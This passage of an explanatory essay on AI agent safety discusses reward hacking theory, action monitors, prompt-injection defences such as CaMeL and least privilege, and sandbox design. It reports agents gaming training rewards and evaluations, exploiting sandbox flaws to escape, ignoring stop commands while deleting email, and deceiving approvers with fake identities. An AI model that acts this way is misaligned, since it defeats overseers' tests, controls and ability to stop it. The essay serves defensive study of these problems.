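The last figure comes from a secondary account, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers gave the agent tasks such as cleaning up old code branches, and varied how precisely they worded the request and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 142 risky actions, and auto mode blocked 27 of them. The reported rates imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the AI reviewer, because auto mode exempts some actions, such as edits inside the project folder. Another AI model classified most of the actions, with some human checking, and the requests were harder than ordinary ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in everyday use, but it shows that a low miss rate on clear dangers may not carry over to unclear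 ones.

The agent may also persuade its reviewer. Anthropic therefore shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's own messages and the results its tools return, which might contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic included the removed material, the reviewer became worse at recognising actions that went too far. In tests by Guan and colleagues, however, monitors generally did best with everything available. More information can evidently help or hurt a reviewer, depending on the kind of failure and whether the agent's account of itself is misleading. A company could run both kinds of monitor, since one that reads the agent's reasoning may catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action.

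A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, a problem that also troubled the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Adding another AI to check the reviewer helps only if the two fail in different cases. Companies can test a reviewer on actions they already know to be dangerous, as Anthropic did, but such tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program), and the agent might respond with a command that overwrites the code's shared history. The reviewer would see both the request and the command, and wrongly treat the request as permission.

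## Why can a badly specified goal survive full transparency?

The reviewer in that example didn't know what the user meant "clean up" to cover, and a fuller record of the agent's run would not have supplied that information. The same problem arises whenever people give an agent a goal that leaves out part of what they care about. To judge the goal, overseers have to compare it with what people want, but the record contains only what somebody wrote down.

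### Ten units of effort

Suppose a company's agent has ten units of effort to divide between the quality of a product, *q*, and its safety, *s*. The true value of the result to the company is

*V* = √*q* + √*s*

Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on the same thing adds less than the one before. But the company finds quality easy to measure and safety hard, so it tells the agent to maximise *M* = √*q*.

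| Effort on quality | Effort on safety | Measured score *M* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The company would do best by splitting the ten units evenly between quality and safety, but the agent puts all ten into quality because that gives the highest score. Moving the last unit from safety to quality raises the score by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

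Suppose an auditor has full transparency. The trace lists where each unit of effort went. In its chain of thought, the agent correctly reasons that another unit on quality will raise the score. An inspection of its internals confirms that its only aim is to maximise *M*. Every logged step is correct by the measure, so an auditor who checks the run against the measure will pass it. The trace also shows that no effort went to safety, but only someone who already knows that the company values safety would recognise this as a fault.

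Early results could mislead the company, because the score and the true value rise together in the upper half of the table. If the agent started with all its effort on safety and improved slowly, the company would have good evidence that its measure worked, until the agent passed the even split.

Telling the agent to maximise *V* would require a perfect specification of *V*. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an agent's reward to a contract and argues that perfect specification is routinely impossible for both. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and describing them all would be impractical. Engineers also can't turn everything people value into a usable reward, and new information arrives after the contract is signed. New information also limits what designers could achieve by adding their intentions to the record, because they may have no view about a particular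 case until the agent presents them with it.

### When is a measure safe to maximise?

Two mathematical results describe how far a flawed measure can lead an agent astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent could improve its score on a stand-in measure, or proxy, while doing worse by the true one. They call the two measures hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the measures rank in opposite orders:

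*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *J*₁ and *J*₂ are a policy's expected totals under the true measure and the proxy, respectively. The company's two measures are hackable because *M* ranks the 10–0 split above the even one and *V* ranks it below.

In the researchers' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy goal counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot will never prefer an option that the owner likes less, so leaving something out of a goal is not always dangerous.

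That second proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90 percent of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

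Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true measure does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same score. This remains true if the agent is restricted to policies that score nearly as well as possible, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true measure and still distinguishes between policies. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

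The theorem does not predict that an agent will hack its measure, and the researchers call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements between a proxy and the true goal. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable under this definition because it gives a robot no credit for solving climate change, but no robot will stumble on that solution while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that reward hacking should cover only cases where the proxy was reasonable to begin with and true reward falls below some threshold.

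Experiments also give mixed results. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. But EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it could not produce high rates of hacking in any training run it was able to study.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Limited resources force trade-offs among all of these attributes. If the agent keeps improving its score until the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal falls to its minimum. As long as any of an omitted attribute remains, the agent can give up a little more of it to gain more of one that the goal includes, which is why safety ends at zero in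 the effort example.

The company's loss there is limited to 1.31 (4.47 − 3.16), because effort on safety can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The omitted attributes must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually takes utility below any given level.

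The researchers illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. They tell the system to maximise the first two. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, eventually ending below its starting point. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

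These results describe an agent that pursues its score without limit. An agent that fixes one fault in a program and stops may never reach the point where the losses begin. But neither proof depends on how much an observer can see, so complete records would not change the outcome unless somebody acted on them.

### A proof that the agent followed the rules

Some agent systems are mathematically guaranteed to keep good records. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose changes. A central meta-agent checks each proposal against invariants, statements that must always be true, such as "The system can spend at most $100,000." It then accepts or rejects the proposal and records the decision and the reason in a log that nobody can delete from.

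Sterling proves that this design's invariants hold even if the agents hallucinate or are compromised by a prompt injection, and that the log faithfully records every decision. He acknowledges that real software has bugs, so he recommends further safeguards around it. Still, this design is about as close to perfectly auditable as a design can be.

His guarantees explicitly exclude failures caused by a poorly specified invariant, which the system will enforce anyway, misbehaving in the real world as a result. For example, suppose a manager's $100,000 limit counts money paid this year but not money promised for later years. An agent proposes a ten-year lease at $90,000 a year. The meta-agent accepts it, and the log contains a correct proof that the agent stayed within its limit, even though the company now owes $900,000.

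### Rewards for cheating in training

OpenAI found similar mismatches when it reviewed the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. It found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, got access to the program, and copied it into its submission. Because the copy matched, the agent received a reward, which made it more likely to do the same in future.

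In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a test version of a social media site and make the post show a particular update time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent looked for another route, as with the impossible tasks in the later incident. It discovered that its browser had administrator privileges and used them to take control of the machine and change the time, which training also rewarded.

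In both cases the agent produced the result that the task asked for. OpenAI found the evidence in the agents' reasoning, but only after the rewards had reinforced the behaviour. The company says that the boundary between cheating and legitimate problem-solving is hard to draw, because people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, which would often be a good way for a programmer to do the same job.

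A test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on where an evaluator draws that boundary. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

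METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR excluded the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although METR worked from one set of runs and had access to the model's raw chain of thought. More detailed transcripts might reveal further cheating, but whether cheating should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator interested in honest programming work should count a stolen answer as a failure, while one worried about what the model could do to a computer network might count it as evidence of ability.

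The models themselves may not recognise the boundary either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined in its hacking tests sometimes attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 percent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent can therefore give a truthful account of its reasons that contains no admission of wrongdoing for a monitor to find.

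### When the specification is right but the agent learns something else

Looking inside an agent is more useful when the designers specified the right goal but the agent learned a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a separate way for an AI system to acquire an unintended goal. In a well-known example, developers trained an agent to play a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. It behaved as intended in training but went wrong when the coin was somewhere else.

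In the coin example, the reward was correct, so the designers can compare the agent's goal with it. If they could read the learned goal as "reach the end of the level", they would know something was wrong before anyone moved the coin. Examining the agent in the effort example would show them that it was pursuing *M*, exactly as instructed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together.

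| | Agent learned the specified goal | Agent learned another goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification is right** | No fault in the goal | Comparing the two reveals the fault |
| **Specification is wrong** | Comparing the two reveals nothing | Comparing the two reveals a difference, but retraining the agent to match the specification would teach it the wrong goal |

So far, researchers can read goals from a model's internals only in simple settings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that moves across a grid towards a target. The researchers recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the target's from its internal state, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. But they already knew the agent's goal, and finding an unknown goal in a large model is much harder.

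One such goal is the approval of whatever program or person grades the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks its approval can look identical to one that wants what its designers want, so a log of actions from training can't distinguish them. The researchers also consider the model's written reasoning a poor measure, since it may not mention the grader.

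In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents about how to write a loop in a program. In the first set, the grader preferred a compact style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the ordinary one. In the second set, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy writes in the compact style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's by 50 percentage points.

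The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preference for other authorities stayed near zero. On a test in which finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, a late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method also worked on a model with a known fault. After other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, its preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 points.

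Such tests can show that a model follows the grader when the grader and the developer disagree, but not whether the developer asked for the right thing.

### If people can see the fault, can't they repair it?

An advocate of transparency can accept all of this and still reply that people learn what is wrong with a goal by watching an agent pursue it. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. People could see that the score was a bad measure without having a formula for good racing. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. METR recognised the exploits in its own test and warned readers about the results. METR is also somewhat reassured that OpenAI noticed and reported its model's misconduct.

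This reply is right about many cases, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper includes a model of how such repair could work. In the model, a person sees every state of the world up to that point at regular intervals, and may give the agent a new goal or switch it off. If the agent is free to waste resources, the person can't guarantee any benefit, because the agent could destroy something valuable between two checks for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once.

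The prospects are better if the agent wastes nothing and gives up one attribute only to gain another. The person can then make steady progress by telling the agent to pursue the attributes that matter most at present, and revising the list as the world changes. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks and does not interfere with her ability to revise its goal. The person in the model also knows her own preferences perfectly, including those she left out of the goal, so she can judge the recorded events against them.

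The effort example illustrates the timing condition. Suppose the agent starts with two units on quality and eight on safety, and moves one unit to quality every hour. If the company checks after three hours, it finds an even split, the best possible result. If it checks after eight hours, the record is just as complete, but safety has fallen to zero and the true value to 3.16, below its initial 4.24.

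For repair to work outside the model, people have to recognise what is missing, be able to undo the harm, and have time to change the agent. Recognising what is missing is easy when a boat goes round in circles. It is much harder when the goal leaves out the well-being of an online community, which may decline for many reasons. A reviewer who shares the blind spot of the person who wrote the goal may also notice nothing. The company that merged a married couple into one customer would probably learn of its mistake when the couple complained, and it could then use the trace to find other couples with the same problem.

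That company could separate the two records again if it had kept the originals, but it could not take back an email that had sent one person's private details to another. A goal that leads to irreversible actions has to be specified correctly the first time, because finding the fault afterwards protects only later customers.

How long a repair takes depends on where the fault is. A company can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but if a model has learned a bad goal from its rewards, the developer has to correct the rewards and train it again. Until then, anyone who uses the model has to do without it or accept the risk. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack on July 25, along with models derived from it. This was easier because the company had never intended to release the model. A business that relied on such a model every day would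 find it harder to stop.

A repair may also leave a smaller fault. If the company in the effort example notices the zero and requires at least one unit on safety, the agent will spend exactly one there and the other nine elsewhere. The true value rises from 3.16 to 4.00, still below the best possible 4.47, and the most obvious sign of trouble is gone. If the developer instead penalises whatever a monitor flags, the agent may learn to hide its reasoning. METR says it could become more worried about future models if they showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

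### Better tests and limited optimisation

Better tests are the most direct remedy for a bad specification. EleutherAI found that weak tests rewarded deliberate exploits and also passed honest work that contained errors, so improving tests is worthwhile even if agents rarely cheat. But a stricter test of the result would not have caught the agent that copied the software library, because its copy was correct. OpenAI would have had to check how the agent produced the result as well, or block its access to the original program.

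Skalse and colleagues expect the rewards that developers use in training to remain hackable. They recommend using such rewards only to train an agent in a controlled setting, then validating the agent separately before release. They also suggest limiting how hard an agent pursues its measure. For example, the company could tell its agent to stop when *M* reaches 2.5. Starting from zero, the agent would spend 6.25 units on quality and leave 3.75 for safety, for a true value of 4.44, almost the maximum. With a target of 3.1, the true value would be only 3.72. The company would therefore need some idea of a sensible target, though not a complete description of what it wants.

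Another approach is to forbid the agent from changing anything not included in its goal. Suppose the company has spent three units on quality and five on safety, and has two left. An agent that must leave safety alone can still spend those two on quality and reach the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, a suitable measure rises only when true utility rises. They also admit that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

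### Agents that are unsure of their goals

Designers can also build an agent to treat its instructions as evidence of what people want rather than a complete statement of it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) mentions one such approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent and a person work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to learn it from what the person says and does.

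Suppose the company's agent assigns a 50 percent probability to each of two possibilities: the company cares only about quality, or it cares about quality and safety equally. The expected value of its work is then √*q* + ½√*s*, which is highest when eight units go to quality and two to safety. If the company does care about safety, this split is worth 4.24, compared with 3.16 for the agent that took its instructions literally.

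The uncertain agent also has a reason to ask the company what it cares about. Without asking, the agent expects a value of 3.54. If it asks, it is equally likely to learn that the company cares only about quality, and choose the 10–0 split for a value of 3.16, or that the company cares about both, and choose the even split for a value of 4.47. The average is 3.82, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the value to the company by less than 0.28.

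If an agent asks the user before it acts, the answer can supply the standard that the record lacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists among its failures an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". If the agent had first shown the user a list of the files, the user could have corrected it in a few seconds.

Because of approval fatigue, however, an agent should save its questions for actions that are important or hard to undo. It also has to realise that there is something to ask. If the agent in the effort example gave no weight to the possibility that safety mattered, it would put all ten units into quality without asking the company, which would receive only an accurate record of what the agent had done.

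## Why can an unsafe action space survive full transparency?

Even an agent with the right goal can do damage by mistake or on a stranger's instructions. For example, the account it uses to remove duplicate customer records may also let it erase the whole customer table, even if the company carefully logs its queries.

Let *A* be an agent's action space, *R*(*A*) the set of outcomes the agent can bring about by some sequence of actions in *A*, and *F* the set of outcomes the company wants to rule out. The action space is safe if

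*R*(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

which means that no sequence of available actions leads to a forbidden outcome. A log adds a record of each action but leaves *A* unchanged, so *R*(*A*) stays the same too.

A log can still make a forbidden outcome less likely, because somebody may notice trouble early and step in. But small risks add up when an agent acts often. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of erasing the table each time it acts, and acts 1,000 times a day. If nobody intervenes, it has about a 97 percent chance of erasing the table within a year (1 − 0.99999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the account has no permission to erase the table, the chance is zero, as long as the permission system works.

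### Four dangerous properties

An agent has excess permissions if it can do things its task doesn't require. Such permissions make other failures worse, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction can do as much damage as its account allows. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes a security specialist who warns that the "blast radius" of a mistake grows as an agent gains access to more data, tools and outside systems. Complete records would list the agent's permissions, but somebody would still have to withdraw the unnecessary ones.

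Irreversible actions are dangerous because overseers can't correct them afterwards. Whether an action is irreversible often depends on the environment. A company can undo a deletion if it has a backup that the agent can't also delete. A log can be a safeguard here too, since the company can restore the data if the log stores the old value of every field, but the company can't use a log to take back a message that a stranger has already read.

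Agents can act so quickly that overseers have little time to intervene. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the program by hand. She could see the failure as it happened, but her instruction had never restricted the agent's access to the account. If that access had only allowed it to move messages to a holding folder, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

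Finally, permitted steps can combine into a forbidden outcome. Huang imagines an approval record that shows 47 approved steps but not where they lead. Checking each permission separately doesn't solve this. Reviewing an agent's 20 tools one at a time takes 20 checks, but the tools form 1,140 different groups of three. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, likewise concludes that developers have to test whole runs as well as the separate parts.

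### Three permissions that are harmless alone

A personal assistant might be allowed to read its user's private mail, read web pages and send messages. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against this combination, which it describes more generally as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

Permission to read mail, read web pages or send messages is fairly harmless by itself. An assistant that can only read mail may summarise it badly, but can't send it to anyone. One that can only read web pages may come across a malicious instruction, but has nothing private to reveal. One that can only send messages knows only what its user has told it. An assistant with all three permissions may read a web page on which a stranger has planted an instruction, mistake the instruction for its user's wish, look up something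 in the private mail and send it to the stranger.

| Capability removed | Why the leak fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The assistant has nothing private to send | A stranger may get it to send unwanted messages |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The stranger's instruction never reaches the assistant | The assistant may send private data by mistake |
| Communication with the outside | The data has no way out | The assistant may give its user false information |

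Logging does not close any of these routes. The log would have entries for the page, the mail and the message, and each would record a permitted action. With full transparency, an overseer could also see that the assistant had mistaken the stranger's text for an instruction. But the message would already have been sent by the time anyone read this, unless a program had checked it first and blocked it.

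Removing a capability can be harder than removing a tool, because many tools do more than their names suggest. A tool for reading email exposes the agent to untrusted content, because anyone can send mail to the user. A tool for reading the web can also send data out, because requesting a page sends information to the site that hosts it. Willison mentions a single tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that combined all three capabilities.

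By June 2025, researchers had shown that more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, were vulnerable to data leaks. The makers fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the route the data could take out. This is good evidence that narrowing the action space works. But a maker can do this only for its own product, and users often connect tools from several makers.

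### Instructions and data in one stream

The underlying design flaw is that the model receives instructions and untrusted data as a single sequence of tokens, which the surrounding software assembles from the user's request, the company's rules, emails and web pages. Labels can mark where each part came from, but they are tokens too, and the model has no separate input reserved for commands.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text that someone typed into a form as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable method for language models, which are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language.

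Training models to resist injected instructions helps, but according to *Twin Agent* (2026), such models remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to the defence. Companies sell filters that they claim detect 95 percent of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

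An interpretability probe might detect that the model was treating a sentence from a web page as a command, and software could then block the next action. This would be useful, but the probe would make errors like any other filter, so better interpretability would not provide the separation between instructions and data that the model lacks.

### Least privilege and isolation

Under least privilege, the software around an agent grants it only the permissions its current task needs and withdraws them when the task ends. An assistant that is summarising mail needs to read it but does not need to send anything. It can look up a train without access to the mailbox. To tell a colleague that the user is running late, it needs permission to send one message to one address. If the assistant keeps notes between tasks, text from a web page could remain in them and resurface in a task with access to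 private mail, so the software must also keep each task's notes separate.

Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal that applies the same rule within a task. Whenever an agent delegates part of its plan, it attaches a "Delegation Capability Token" that specifies the permitted authority. That authority comes from the parent task, not from the wording of the user's request.

Some tasks need all three capabilities. To answer a client's question, an assistant may have to consult a private contract, check a supplier's current price online, and send a reply. Least privilege can't rule out a leak here without making the task impossible.

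Isolation puts a barrier between the agent and whatever it could harm. A sandbox protects a computer network, and a separate development database protects live data. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) isolates the contents of documents. When the agent fetches an invoice, a trusted program stores the original and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. The agent can use the number in its plan or pass it to another agent, but only a trusted program can exchange it for the invoice. In 496 test cases with attacks, private data leaked in 3.2 percent with this system and in 94 percent without protection. The agent can still leak whatever the summary contains, so designers must choose its contents carefully.

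Willison describes a simpler form of isolation for a customer service agent. The agent turns a customer's question about a car into a database query, and the software removes the customer's words before the agent sees the results. An instruction hidden in the question, such as a demand for a large discount, can no longer affect the reply.

### Dry runs, undo and approval

In a dry run, an agent tries out its plan where mistakes do no harm. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents Randori, an agent that does this for banking tasks. It writes a program, tests it on an artificial account and corrects it until it works, then runs it on the real account. No outside text enters the dry run, so a stranger can't influence the program while the agent is revising it. Because it corrects the program beforehand, the agent also avoids repeating a payment after getting stuck halfway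 through a live run. But a dry run can't reveal a problem that exists only in the real account.

Undo lets people reverse an agent's actions after the real run. For example, a mail program can keep deleted messages for 30 days and hold outgoing ones for ten minutes before sending them. The delay makes monitoring much more useful because it gives overseers time to stop a leak. Backups have to be outside the agent's action space, since an agent that can erase them can make its deletions permanent.

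For actions that remain irreversible, the software can require approval. Ma and Schmid address the danger that an agent gets approval for one action and then carries out another. Their system works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an invoice to a named approver.
2. A trusted program writes out the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and computes a code from it.
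3. A policy engine approves or refuses that exact request. It may also require the user to confirm.
4. A separate program, the only one able to send email, recomputes the code. It sends the invoice only if the code matches and the approval is recent and unused.

If the agent changes the recipient after step 3, the code no longer matches and the email does not go out. Tamper-evident logs use similar codes, but only to expose a change afterwards.

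### Separating the plan from untrusted data

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models so that the one choosing actions never reads untrusted text. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and can use tools, while a "quarantined" model reads mail and web pages but has no tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this idea with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

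1. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email where the privileged model can't read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

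An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program is already complete when the quarantined model reads the email. It might still cause that model to return a stranger's address. Willison's original design has this weakness, which the tags and policies are meant to correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that for some plans the tags must track the program's choices as well as the data, because a choice based on private data can itself reveal something about that data.

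### How well does the separation work?

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in ordinary office and banking tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks and also combined each task with nine attacks. Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the table counts only completed runs.

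| Agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |

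Separation alone stopped all but five of 622 attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of user task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain, and these attacks almost always failed. Two of them succeeded on a task in which the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The agent's plan allowed it to use any of its tools if the file called for them, so the attacker did not need to add a step. Turning the policies on stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 66 of 96 to 36. The policies may prevent more than five attacks in practice, because a real attacker would study the defence and concentrate on whatever it left open.

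A perfect benchmark score does not guarantee that a defence will always work. Garby and colleagues calculate that their defence's true success rate could be as low as 92.4 percent even with no failures in their tests on the harder combinations. They therefore proved that their interpreter tracks the flow of information correctly, and had a computer check the proof. They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including a way to infer secrets from which steps a program skips.

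Ma and Schmid's system, which does not use CaMeL's fixed plan, also made the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, it let through 0.64 percent of 629 attacks, compared with 31 percent for an unprotected agent, and completed 61 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 70 percent. However, these runs used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and the researchers were testing their own system.

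Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when protected agents call one another, because one agent may accept another's untrusted data as an instruction. They extended CaMeL to separate data from instructions in messages between agents as well. This lowered the success rate of attacks to 0.0 percent, from 12.9 percent without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with each agent protected individually. Stronger models lost less usefulness than weaker ones.

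*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. This is harder because the privileged model has to plan for screens it will never see. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, the protected agent completed 31 (28 percent) on the first attempt and 62 (57 percent) in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure assumes that somebody can recognise which attempt succeeded. False information on the screen could also steer the agent into the wrong branch of its own plan, and none of the defences the researchers tried reliably stopped this.

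### When the rules are wrong

Much of the lost usefulness comes from tasks that depend on untrusted data. For example, a strict policy stops an agent from paying a friend whose bank details are on a website, because the payment would use information from the website. Garby and colleagues let Randori's planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before it reads any. Using one model, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with these exceptions and 30 without them.

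But each exception also gives attackers a way in. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request, and the agent followed it. The user had authorised the agent to obey the file, so a rule about where data comes from could stop the fraud only by forbidding the task. Garby and colleagues report that an attack of this kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers considered it out of scope.

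Rules may also be too broad. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that their system will carry out a permitted action on the wrong document, or for the wrong person, if the policy does not distinguish the wrong one from the right one. Even perfect enforcement would not prevent this error, because the fault is in the policy.

Ordinary users would also have to write and maintain these policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system. He hopes designers will find good default rules and a clear way to present them. Without those, users would have to confirm every unusual action, which can cause approval fatigue.

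### When the barrier has a flaw

An agent's action space depends on its abilities as well as its permissions. If a sandbox has a hidden flaw, only an agent capable of finding the flaw can use it to escape. A sandbox that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for its successor, even if the sandbox's code hasn't changed.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was one of several such failures that summer. TechTarget reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers during a test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In several of the incidents, the model used an opening that its testers had left by accident.

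People who approve actions are also part of the barrier, and an agent may try to deceive them. According to TechTarget, AISI reported that one of Anthropic's models created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Ma and Schmid tie an approval to an exact request, which prevents later changes to the request but does not help if the approver has been misled.

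Barriers still have some value despite these failures. Many of the tests measured models' ability to break into computers, so the models were unusually likely to probe their surroundings. A company can also use several barriers, but as with monitors, this helps much less if they share a weakness, such as a single password that opens them all.

### What records add to a barrier

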